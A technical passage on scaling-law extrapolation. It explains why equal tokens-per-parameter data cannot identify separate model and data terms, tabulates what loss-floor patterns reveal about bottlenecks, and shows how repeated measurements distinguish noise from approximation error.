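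Someone who trained only the three models on the diagonal would see the loss fall smoothly from 0.2600 to 0.2501 but could not tell why. The same happens with language models if the number of tokens is always 20 times the number of parameters. When α and β are equal, A/N^α + B/(20N)^β is a single power law in N, and no amount of such data can separate A from B. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that, on Wikipedia text, the fitted A was 4.26 million when model size and data grew together and 239 when they varied separately.

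The method of Schram and colleagues stops unpromising models early, which can cut the compute needed to fit a scaling law by up to 98.7%. For this check, though, we also need some of the models that do badly, since they show where each floor lies.

| Pattern | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| More data stops helping, but a larger model lowers the floor | the smaller model, as trained, is a bottleneck | that its class lacks a better function, since larger models may simply be easier to train |
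| A larger model stops helping, but more data lowers the loss | the sample is a bottleneck | that the error is all estimation error, if more data also meant more training steps |
| A larger model does worse on the same data | this training procedure overfits or is unstable at that size | that the larger class is unsuitable, since a penalty or more data may help |
| Neither helps | all the models tried share a limit | that the limit is the Bayes risk |

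*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) reports the second and third patterns together on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where more data lowered the floor and larger models overfitted. The additive law cannot describe this, because under that law a larger model always has a lower loss.

The last pattern is the easiest to misread. Suppose the bin example had no noise and the target were x + cos(2π × 10⁶x)/√2. The added wave has variance 0.25 and oscillates far too fast for 30 bins to capture, so the table would look practically the same. But the floor would be entirely approximation error, and a class that included such waves could remove it.

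If we can measure the output twice at the same input, we can tell the two cases apart. Half the mean squared difference between independent repeats estimates the noise variance, whatever the target is. This estimate would be about 0.25 in the noisy example and zero for the wave. An engineer can repeat a movement of the robot arm and compare the torques. With language this is rarely possible, because few long passages occur twice with independent continuations. We can instead try a different model family or add missing inputs. If the floor falls, the old floor was above the Bayes risk for the inputs now in use, but if it stays, we still don't know its cause.
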